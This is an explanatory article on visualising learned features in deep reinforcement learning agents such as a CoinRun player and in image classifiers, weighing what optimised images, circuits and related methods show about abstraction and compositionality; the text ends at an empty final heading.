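# Visualising learned features in deep reinforcement learning: evidence for abstraction and compositionality, and its reliability

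## What is being pictured, and what abstraction and compositionality would mean

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to act. The network, or agent, receives observations from an environment such as a video game, chooses actions and collects rewards. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Nobody specifies which properties of the input the agent should detect. Its hidden layers (the layers between input and output) come to respond to certain properties, known as features, and researchers make pictures to find out what those features are. Some people read the pictures as evidence that an agent has formed abstract concepts, and that it builds complex concepts out of simple ones. Whether a picture can support either claim depends on what "abstract" and "builds" mean, and on what the picture shows.

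### An agent that plays from pixels

Much of the work on picturing agents uses CoinRun, a game designed at OpenAI and described by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. Collecting the coin brings the only reward, which is a fixed amount. A program generates each level at random, so an agent can keep meeting new ones. This matters because agents memorise the levels they train on. One network that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 16,000 levels still did noticeably worse on new ones.

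In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CoinRun agent small enough to describe in full. Its input is one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The agent has no memory of earlier frames, so the game paints in the top left corner two grey squares whose shades show the character's horizontal and vertical speed.

The image first passes through five convolutional layers. In each layer, small grids of weights slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies a grid's weights by the numbers underneath, adds the products, and replaces any negative total with zero. Each grid produces one channel, which is effectively a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the image. The first layer has 16 channels with 7 by 7 grids, and the other four have 32 channels each, with 5 by 5 grids. Between most of the layers, a pooling step merges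 each 2 by 2 block of positions into one. "Unit" means either a single neuron or a whole channel.

A unit in a convolutional layer can only respond to the part of the image that feeds into it, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of that region:

r = 1 + Σ (k − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

The sum runs over the layers up to the unit's own, k is the width of a layer's grid, and the stride is how far the grid moves at each step. If the convolutions in the CoinRun agent move one pixel at a time and the pooling steps move two, the five convolutional layers have receptive fields 7, 16, 24, 42 and 78 pixels wide. A unit in the third layer therefore responds to a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, which is large enough to contain a coin and the wall beside it. It cannot respond to the relation between a coin at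 one edge of the screen and an enemy at the other, even if its picture seems to show that relation.

Two dense layers, of 256 and 512 units, follow the convolutions, and each of their units has a separate weight for every position and channel below it. Nine of the final layer's ten outputs give the policy, a probability for each available action. The tenth is the value function, the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. A discount of 0.999 per time step makes a distant coin worth less than a near one. Since an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, a perfect value estimate at the start would be between about 0.61 and 0.95 times the coin's reward.

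Training ran for around two billion time steps with the proximal policy optimisation algorithm. The algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the value estimate from before it. If the result was better than the estimate, the action becomes more likely in similar frames, and if it was worse, less likely. The algorithm also corrects the estimate. Nobody labels the coins, so a coin detector will form only if detecting coins, or something that goes along with them, helps the agent earn reward.

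Researchers picture the inside of such an agent in several ways:

- An optimised image is an input that a computer synthesises, adjusting pixels step by step, to excite a unit as strongly as possible.
- Top examples are the real observations, or patches of them, that excite a unit most.
- A saliency map marks which parts of one observation most affect an output.
- Attribution divides an output, such as the value estimate, into contributions from inputs or hidden units.
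- A two-dimensional map draws each observation as a dot and puts observations with similar hidden activity close together, as Zahavy and colleagues (2016), in *Graying the Black Box*, did for an agent that plays Breakout.
- A position plot shows where in its environment an agent stands when a unit is active.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still follows this practice, comparing five CoinRun agents with saliency maps and reconstructed images.

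### Abstraction as ignoring the right things

*An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) describes forming an abstraction as the ability to "selectively ignore irrelevant details". An agent that abstracts responds the same way to situations that look different but share something that matters for the task. In reinforcement learning, a state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) formally defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps every state to an abstract state, usually mapping many states to the same one. The agent then chooses its action in state s using only φ(s). The resulting value loss is the gap in expected reward between the best possible policy and the best policy that depends only on φ(s).

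Abel gives the example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The walker's position has two coordinates, but the sideways one doesn't affect the best action or the remaining distance. Dropping it reduces a grid of N by M cells to M abstract states without loss.

Researchers have given several answers to the question of how much an abstraction can discard before it does harm. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted these answers into five types. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* restates the types and the main results. In the table, each type permits every merger that the types above it permit, and usually more.

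| Two states may merge if they agree in | Does planning over the merged states still give an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| immediate rewards, and the chances of reaching each abstract state, for every action | Yes |
| the value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| the value of every action under optimal play | Yes |
| the best action and its value | Yes |
| the best action only | Not always |

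The last row fails because the merger discards the value of each state, which an agent needs to decide whether to go there. Walsh and colleagues show the differences in a small grid world whose states have an X position, a Y position, a colour and a counter. One action gives a lower reward for some colours than for others, so an abstraction that preserves the value of every action must keep colour. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the X and Y positions. Merging by best action alone keeps only X, and planning with X alone gives a worse policy. Whether colour is an "irrelevant detail" therefore depends on what the abstraction has to preserve.

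These types require exact agreement, but a neural network's activity hardly ever agrees exactly between two frames. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) relaxes the condition so that similar states can merge too. If the action values of merged states differ by at most ε, the value loss is at most 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward and γ is the discount. With CoinRun's discount of 0.999, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is a million, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is tiny.

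Value-preserving abstractions also need not match human concepts. In CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level. An abstraction that ignored the coin, but kept the distance to the end of the level and the obstacles on the way, would preserve value as well as one that tracked the coin. The theory counts both as good abstractions for that game, and only a game with coins in other places would distinguish them.

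The definition gives two checks for a single unit. Its response should persist when appearance changes, for example when the background is different or the coin has a new colour, style or position. The response should also stop when the relevant property is removed, for example when an experimenter deletes the coin and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged. Both checks are needed because a unit that is always active passes the first, and a unit tuned to one exact frame passes the second.

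### Compositionality as reuse of parts

A representation is compositional, in the account that Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical principles of embodied reinforcement learning*, take over from the study of language, if it consists of parts and there are rules for how the parts combine. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, writes this as an equation. If an input x consists of parts a and b, and f gives the network's representation, then

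f(x) = f(a) ∘ f(b)

where ∘ is some fixed way of combining two representations, such as adding them. Learned representations rarely obey the equation exactly, so Andreas measures how far they miss. The experimenter first describes every input in terms of known parts, then picks a rule of combination and a measure of distance. A computer searches for one vector per part such that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the network's real representations. The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error. It is zero exactly when the equation holds.

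Whether a unit counts as compositional can depend on the rule assumed for combining colour and shape, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a unit's activity is 5 for a yellow coin, 3 for a red coin and 4 for a yellow gem. If colour and shape combine by addition, going from yellow to red lowers activity by 2 whatever the shape, so a red gem should give 2. A measured 2 would fit. Now suppose another unit has activity 5 for a yellow coin and 0 for the other three combinations. Addition would give −5 for the red gem instead of 0, but multiplying a colour factor by a shape factor fits all four values exactly if the factors for red and gem are both zero.

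Andreas proves that if every input has its own description and the rule may be anything, some rule always brings the error to zero, so the experimenter has to commit to a restricted rule beforehand. The error can also be low because some kinds of representation break up easily into almost any parts. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) controls for this by dividing the error for real visual attributes by the error for attributes assigned at random.

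A low error also doesn't mean that a network performs well. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects to a listener in a made-up code. Pairs with more compositional codes had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and new objects (correlation 0.50), but they also earned less reward overall (correlation 0.57). Many low-error codes were trivial, such as sending the same message every time. Two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned nearly the same reward on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59.

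Testing whether a game-playing agent meets this definition requires two kinds of experiment. One presents known parts in new combinations, such as an enemy on a kind of platform where enemies never stood during training, and checks whether the units that respond to each part still do. The other changes a single part and compares the change in the representation with what the rule predicts. A picture of a coin beside a wall can't replace either experiment, because it would look the same if the network had stored the coin and wall together as a single template.

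### Two units with the same picture

In this invented example, a CoinRun agent has two units in a dense layer, where a unit can respond to only one part of the screen. The coin unit responds to any coin, anywhere on the screen. The yellow-patch unit responds to yellow pixels in a small area to the right of centre, where the coin usually appears. Both units respond most strongly to a yellow coin in that area, and an image optimised to activate either unit shows a yellow coin there.

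| Observation | Coin unit | Yellow-patch unit |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow coin in the area | Active | Active |
| No coin, nothing yellow in the area | Silent | Silent |
| Yellow coin elsewhere on the screen | Active | Silent |
| Blue coin in the area | Active | Silent |
| Yellow crate in the area, no coin | Silent | Active |

If all training frames were like the top two rows, they could not distinguish the two units, whose top examples and optimised images would both match. A frame like any of the other rows would distinguish them. Moving or recolouring the coin tests whether a unit still responds when the coin's appearance changes, and the crate tests whether it stops responding when the coin is gone. The coin unit passes all of these tests, while the yellow-patch unit passes none. Hilton and colleagues found a case similar to the crate in a real agent, in a frame where a curved yellow-brown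 background shape next to a wall was mistaken for a coin and raised the value estimate from 95% to 98%.

### What excites a unit, what it carries, what the agent uses

People who say that a unit "represents coins" may mean that coins activate it, that its activity carries information about coins, or that the agent uses it to deal with coins. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

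Optimised images and top examples are evidence only about what excites a unit, and even that evidence can be incomplete. In the agent that Hilton and colleagues trained, one feature in the third convolutional layer has coins as its top examples. When they searched for top examples at each screen position separately, they found that the feature also responded strongly to the speed square in the top left corner when it was white, which meant the character was running right at full speed.

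A unit carries whatever information someone could work out from its activity. Researchers measure this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a stated property from hidden activity. In a game where the coin always lies beside the end wall, a unit that responds only to that wall carries reliable information about coins, so a probe for coins would succeed on it. Information can also lie in how strongly a unit responds. In the maze-playing agent of *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the strength of the activity seems to encode which object the agent is heading for, but a picture of what excites a unit most shows only what produces the strongest activity.

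A unit's activity is used if it affects the policy or the value estimate. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end of the level and then moved the coin. The agent generally ran past it to the end. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the average value estimate. Such an agent could contain a perfect coin detector that has almost no effect on its policy or value estimate. To find out whether a detector is used, an experimenter has to change the unit's activity or the game and observe what the agent does.

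Attribution comes closest of these pictures to showing how a network uses a feature, but correlated features make it ambiguous. Hilton and colleagues give a toy case in which the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level, with its coin and long wall, comes into view. A network could add 1% each for the coin and the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The two networks' estimates differ only when the coin or the wall appears without the other.

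## What visualisations of image classifiers show about layers, parts and wholes

Most methods for visualising agents' learned features come from research on image classifiers, networks that learn to name the object in a photograph. Much of that research concerns InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which was trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Visualisations of its units show edges in the early layers and parts of animals and objects in later ones. Many people took this as a sign that deep networks build abstract concepts from simpler ones, and expected agents to do the same.

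### How to make an optimised image

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay the same. Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, does the reverse: the weights stay the same and a computer adjusts the image. Let a(x) be the activity of the chosen unit when the network receives image x. The computer looks for the image that makes

a(x) − λR(x)

as large as possible. R(x), the regulariser, is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search runs like this:

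1. Choose a target, such as one neuron at one position or a whole channel.
2. Fill the image with random noise.
3. Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly, by a random amount.
4. Calculate the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much a small change would raise a(x) − λR(x).
5. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that helps: x ← x + η × gradient, where η is the step size.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

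Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) run the search for 1,000 rounds in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. The search generally ends at a local peak, where no small change to the image would activate the unit more, but a quite different image might.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that without the penalty and the random shifts, the image is mostly noise, filled with fine patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at every step suppresses these patterns. Random shifts help because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops exciting the unit when the image moves. Zhu and Cangelosi also describe the image as a sum of waves and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. A learned prior is a stronger constraint. A second network that has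 learned what photographs look like generates the image, and the computer adjusts only that network's input. Learned priors give the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the second network.

Even a simple penalty changes a unit's visualisation. Suppose a tiny edge detector receives two neighbouring pixels, and its activity is the left value minus the right value, with 0 as mid-grey. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared pixel values, the best image has 1 on the left and −1 on the right, a clear edge. If we add a smoothness penalty equal to the squared difference between the two pixels, the best image becomes 0.2 and −0.2. The smoothness penalty has removed four fifths of the contrast from the image, although the unit is unchanged.

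Top examples avoid this problem because they are real images. A researcher can also look at images that excite the unit only moderately, whereas optimisation usually gives a single extreme case. But top examples don't separate features that occur together. If a unit responds to wheels, its top examples will also contain roads, and a researcher can't tell from them which one excites the unit. An optimised image separates them better, because the computer adds things to raise the unit's activity (or lower the penalty).

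The two kinds of picture work best together. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The top examples supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The first image alone would have suggested that the network had learned a more abstract concept than it had.

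### From edges to objects

Researchers described the progression through the layers before they had good optimised images. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus projected the activity of hidden units back into pixels to see which pattern in a photograph had excited a unit at each layer. In 2015 Yosinski and colleagues presented a tool that displays the activity of a network's units live as it processes a webcam stream. *Feature Visualization* added optimised images for every channel of InceptionV1. According to Google Research's announcement of that article (2017), the images show that the network detects edges, then uses edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects.

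The pictures support the order of that chain, but not the claim that later layers use the features of earlier ones, which is about the weights between layers. Part of the order also follows from the architecture, because the receptive fields of early units are too small to cover a dog's head.

Zhu and Cangelosi provide some evidence that architecture doesn't fully explain why early layers show simple features. They made optimised images for three convolutional networks and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer, so small receptive fields cannot account for simple features in its early layers. In MobileNet, the smallest of the convolutional networks, the pictures progressed from edges and fine textures through honeycombs, grids and spirals to fur, eyes and flower-like shapes.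 The transformer's first two layers also produced dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth layer the pictures were complex and organised across the whole image. But Zhu and Cangelosi judged all this by eye, and the transformer's pictures were more diffuse and harder to name.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues (2017) scored how well a unit matched a concept instead of judging the match by eye. They used photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to many concepts, and compared the marked areas with the areas where a unit was strongly active. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 100 pixels, lamps cover 120, and 60 pixels are in both. The unit's score for "lamp" is 60/160, or 0.38.

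*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the method from single concepts to logical formulas. The extended method searches for the combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, whose area best matches the unit's. Suppose that 30 of the same unit's other active pixels lie on candles, and that candles cover 40 pixels. The area for "lamp OR candle" and the unit's area then share 90 of the 170 pixels they cover together. The formula scores 0.53, so it describes the unit better than "lamp" alone.

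A high score for a formula is weaker evidence of composition than it looks. The formula describes when a unit is active, and the network need not contain a lamp detector and a candle detector that feed into that unit. The unit may just detect a bright spot above a thin stem. A unit that responds to unrelated things would also score well, with a formula such as "cat face OR car front". Allowing longer formulas can also raise the best score but never lower it, because the search still includes the shorter ones.

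### Reading the weights as well as the pictures

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give evidence in *Zoom In* that later units do use earlier ones. They looked at pictures of units in neighbouring layers of InceptionV1 and then read the weights between them. Activity in the earlier unit excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Since a convolutional layer has a separate weight for every position in its grid, the weights also show where each part has to be. A circuit is a group of units together with the weights that connect them.

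One unit in a middle-to-late layer detects cars. Its weights make it respond to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and to windows at the top. These weights show that the unit combines detectors for parts in a particular arrangement. A picture of a car would not be enough to show this, because a single stored template could also produce one. An experimenter could test whether the arrangement matters by editing a photograph to put a car's wheels on its roof, which should excite the unit less.

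Compositionality also requires that the network reuse its parts, and the best evidence for this is a family of curve detectors. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. These detectors get their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The 5 by 5 grid of weights from an early curve detector to a later one in the same orientation contains a curve of positive weights, so the later detector responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces all take input from the curve detectors.

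Olah and colleagues also tested the curve detectors with artificial curves of different curvatures and backgrounds, and found that the units did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph that activated one detector, its response gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. They also set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their explanation of how it worked, and the hand-set circuit behaved much like the original.

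Another circuit that bears on abstraction is in InceptionV1, which has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. Across several layers, the network keeps separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and these pathways inhibit each other. Later units take input from both and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. A cruder design could also respond to heads facing either way, by detecting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The weights distinguish between these two designs, whereas optimised images and top examples might not have done so.

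These are a few circuits from one network. Olah and colleagues say that many smaller weights remain unexplained, and when they wrote, they had not yet tested their account of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that the same features form everywhere.

Tabernik, Kristan and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Deep Compositional Networks*, apply a stricter standard for calling a network compositional. They accept that stacked weights are compositions of a kind, but object that ordinary convolutional networks give their parts no explicit structure. They built a network in which every filter is a sum of a few smooth blobs, each with its own learned position, width and weight, so anyone can read off where each part should appear. This network and an ordinary one both classified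 slightly under 70% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 64 to 67% on pictures of kitchen objects. The explicit part structure made almost no difference to accuracy, so high accuracy is not evidence that a network has one.

### From classifiers to agents

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) note that the deeper layers of classifiers contain part-like features, so a new type of object can activate a new combination of them. They suggest that a network that learns to play the Atari game Frostbite may similarly use the same features to represent several copies of the same object. In this game, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, and the screen is full of floes that look alike.

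This is a suggestion about what such a network may do, in a paper otherwise critical of deep learning. Lake and colleagues count compositionality among the ingredients of human learning and find that deep learning models lack many of those ingredients. Convolution alone also explains part of the reuse they describe, because it makes identical floes excite the same channel wherever they are (apart from effects at the edge of the screen). That shared response is little evidence of what the agent has learned, and the dense layers need not preserve it.

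Classifiers and agents also have different reasons to learn a feature. Lake and colleagues describe pattern recognition as finding features common to inputs that share a label, for a classifier, or to states with high value, for an agent. InceptionV1 has to distinguish a hundred kinds of dog because they have different labels, but an agent has no such reason to distinguish two objects that affect its reward in the same way. The classifier studies show that gradient-based training can produce detectors made of parts, but not whether training on reward does so in a particular game.

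### Combining concepts or transforming numbers

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes a more basic objection. A network with l layers calculates one function inside another:

f(x) = g_l(g_{l−1}(… g_1(x)))

Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before. Duede argues that people who say the early numbers stand for simple concepts and the later ones for complex concepts are assuming what they need to show. His example is a network that predicts a property of chemical compounds. Its designers concluded that early layers had learned which elements were present and later layers how elements interact, citing image classifiers as support.

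Duede considers several arguments for the richer reading. One is that convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex, where successive layers of neurons detect increasingly complex things. He replies that the cortex has roughly ten times as many backward signals as forward ones, while the networks have no backward signals. Another argument uses pictures as evidence, such as a saliency map that highlights an eagle's beak and white head. Duede answers that the same map fits many explanations, since inactive units may matter as much as active ones, and networks often rely on accidental cues such as the blurred background of a wildlife photograph.

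A third argument is that information about the object survives from layer to layer. Duede compares this to a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph may keep most of the visual information about the orchard, but it represents the painting. He argues that a layer may likewise represent only the layer before it.

The objection is strong against arguments that rely on saliency maps or on a row of pictures from successive layers. It is weaker against circuits, where the evidence includes what excites a unit, which earlier units feed it and which later units use it. Duede also distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the relational sense, a unit's activity must correspond to something in the world. In the functional sense, it only needs to have an identifiable effect on behaviour, and Duede accepts that networks represent things in this sense. Asking whether an agent represents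 something in the functional sense is close to asking whether it uses a feature.

### Whether a single unit is the right thing to picture

*Feature Visualization* reported an InceptionV1 unit whose optimised images include cats, foxes and cars, which casts doubt on the assumption made so far that single units are worth visualising. Researchers call such units polysemantic. If features are instead directions, meaning particular mixtures of activity across many units, then a picture of one unit shows parts of several features. In earlier work, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found random directions just as meaningful as single units, but Bau and colleagues found single units interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* mostly supports Bau and colleagues' finding.

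*Zoom In* offered superposition as an explanation. In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 appeared to spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that spreading features this way lets a network store more features than it has units. In a hypothetical case, three units each respond to a different kind of dog, and a car excites all three.

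| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second kind of dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Third kind of dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A later unit that calculates the last column, with negative totals set to zero, is active only for the car. Another that calculates unit 1 minus units 2 and 3 would be active only for the first kind of dog. Three units can therefore represent four features. The scheme fails if all three dogs appear in one photograph, because the network would then detect a car. In a layer with n units, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n, so a large layer could represent a great many features that rarely interfere with one another.

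If superposition is common, researchers have to find the feature directions before they can visualise them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. The method found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family and had not been seen in any single unit. It also split some polysemantic units into simpler features.

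Cammarata, one of the discoverers of the car circuit, withdrew the interpretation in October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that no later unit uses the combination of dog units, so nothing in the network performs the step in the last column of the table. He now considers the circuit a case of ordinary generalisation and composition, and says he never saw another like it. He attributes InceptionV1's muddled late layers to its architecture and to weak tools. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, the share of easily interpretable units in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99 and 100%. Units in smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either, but covered broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car.

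The two accounts contradict each other on the cat-and-car unit. *Zoom In* says the unit responds to eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and explicitly rules out a subtle shared feature. Cammarata now holds that it responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). An obvious test would be to show the unit a drawing of a V with no cat or car in it. Among the sceptics quoted in the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, who studied the CoinRun agent with Cammarata, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

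The rest of this debate concerns language models. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, though he adds that the figure depends on what counts as a single job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a different Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) set the same limit on the error for 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A short list of active neurons in one model therefore doesn't guarantee a short list in a larger one.

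Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output, whereas most earlier work studied what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of a Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. Optimised images and top examples would make a unit like this look less coherent than it is.

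## How far optimised images can be trusted: proofs, checks and human experiments

An optimised image shows what drives a unit to its most extreme activity, but people usually want to know how the unit behaves on the photographs or game frames that the network normally receives. Researchers have examined whether the image helps with this by measuring networks, proving theorems and testing people. Most of this work uses InceptionV1 and the method of the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*. The results are a reason for caution about inferring from an optimised image which concept a unit represents.

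### Comparing a picture's route with a photograph's

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reason that if an optimised image explains how InceptionV1 recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units across the network's layers as photographs of cats do. They tested this with images optimised for units in the last layer, because each of those units is meant to detect one known class.

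For ten randomly chosen classes, they recorded the activity in each layer for optimised images and for photographs. To measure how alike two images were in a layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activities for each image and calculates how well the two rankings agree. Photographs of the same class set the top of the scale and photographs of different classes set the bottom:

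score = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Suppose that in some layer the activations for two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, those for a cat and an aeroplane at 0.20, and those for an optimised cat and a cat photograph at 0.21. The score is then (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20), or 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the real scores were about as low through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, an optimised image was no more like photographs of its own class than photographs of unrelated things are. The score rose only in the last third.

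Optimised images have odd colours and textures, so Geirhos and colleagues accept some difference from photographs in the early layers, but they expect a good explanation to match photographs in the middle layers, where units respond to patterns and parts. They also tested whether unfamiliar input alone could explain the low scores. Except in the last few layers, photographs from two other collections, one with no ImageNet classes, still resembled others of their own class far more than optimised images resembled photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, although optimised images may be much more unfamiliar than these photographs.

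The check covers ten classes in one network, and the scale is unreliable in any layer where photographs of the same class are barely more alike than photographs of different classes. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the difference in similarity was below 0.01. An image that fails the check still excites the unit, but by a different route from photographs, so the route that photographs take remains unexplained. An image can also pass and suggest the wrong concept. If a unit responds to grass and its optimised image is a realistic cow on grass, the image would pass but suggest that the unit responds to cows.

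Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can edit a network can make its optimised images show almost anything while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What a function's extremes reveal about the rest

A better search or a better penalty might produce images that pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a perfect search would leave a gap. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x, made of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activity between 0 and 1. A perfect search would find the images with the lowest and highest activity, along with the two activities:

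Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A viewer then uses Φ(f) to predict the unit's activity on other images. Let D be the viewer's rule, which turns Φ(f) into a prediction for every image. One rule needs no insight at all: always predict the value halfway between f_min and f_max. That prediction is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule D and every neural network f, there is another neural network f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) for which, on some image x,

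|f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let x be a single number, such as how yellow a patch of the screen is, and take two units:

A(x) = [max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.8)] / 0.3

B(x) = [max(0, x − 0.2) − max(0, x − 0.5)] / 0.3

Both are tiny neural networks, because replacing negative totals with zero is what the layers of such networks do.

| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
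|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units A and B both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and their maximum of 1 at x = 0.8, so a viewer may see the same two pictures for both. But at x = 0.5, unit A's activity is 0 and unit B's is 1. The viewer can't tell whether the activity there is nearer the minimum or the maximum. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for either unit, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. Because the activity is flat in places, a search for the extremes could stop at other points too. Tilting the flat stretches very slightly would make each extreme unique and leave the gap between the units at x = 0.5 almost as wide.

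Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little. The assumptions in the table generally get stronger from top to bottom, and "roughly" means within any small error the viewer chooses.

| What the viewer knows about f | Do the extremes give f(x), even roughly? | Do they show whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
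| It is a neural network trained to minimise its error | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
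| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A two-pixel image illustrates the row for weighted sums, which may be surprising because few functions are simpler. One unit responds to a bright first pixel and another to a dark second pixel. Both are fully active on bright–dark and silent on dark–bright, but on bright–bright the first is fully active and the second is silent. The penalty that researchers normally add to the search could help here, because it would leave the irrelevant pixel at mid-grey. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty could make such weighted sums predictable, but a unit deep in a network is rarely that simple.

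The theorem guarantees that misleading partners like A and B exist, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but leave open how often this happens. They also tested whether units closer to a straight line are easier to interpret, as the table implies they should be. For 84 InceptionV1 units, they measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps. People understood the units with straighter paths somewhat better (correlation −0.36). A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, was unrelated to how well people did (0.02), so support for the prediction is weak.

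Optimised images sometimes correctly show what part of a network responds to, in cases where researchers already know. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, made them for a network that predicts activity in the human brain. The patterns grew larger and more organised from the first visual area to the fourth, as expected from neuroscience. The images for an area that prefers faces contained eyes, noses and mouths. However, the images for an area that prefers scenes showed only parallel lines, and someone who didn't already know the area's preference would be unlikely to guess it from them.

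### What people can predict from the pictures

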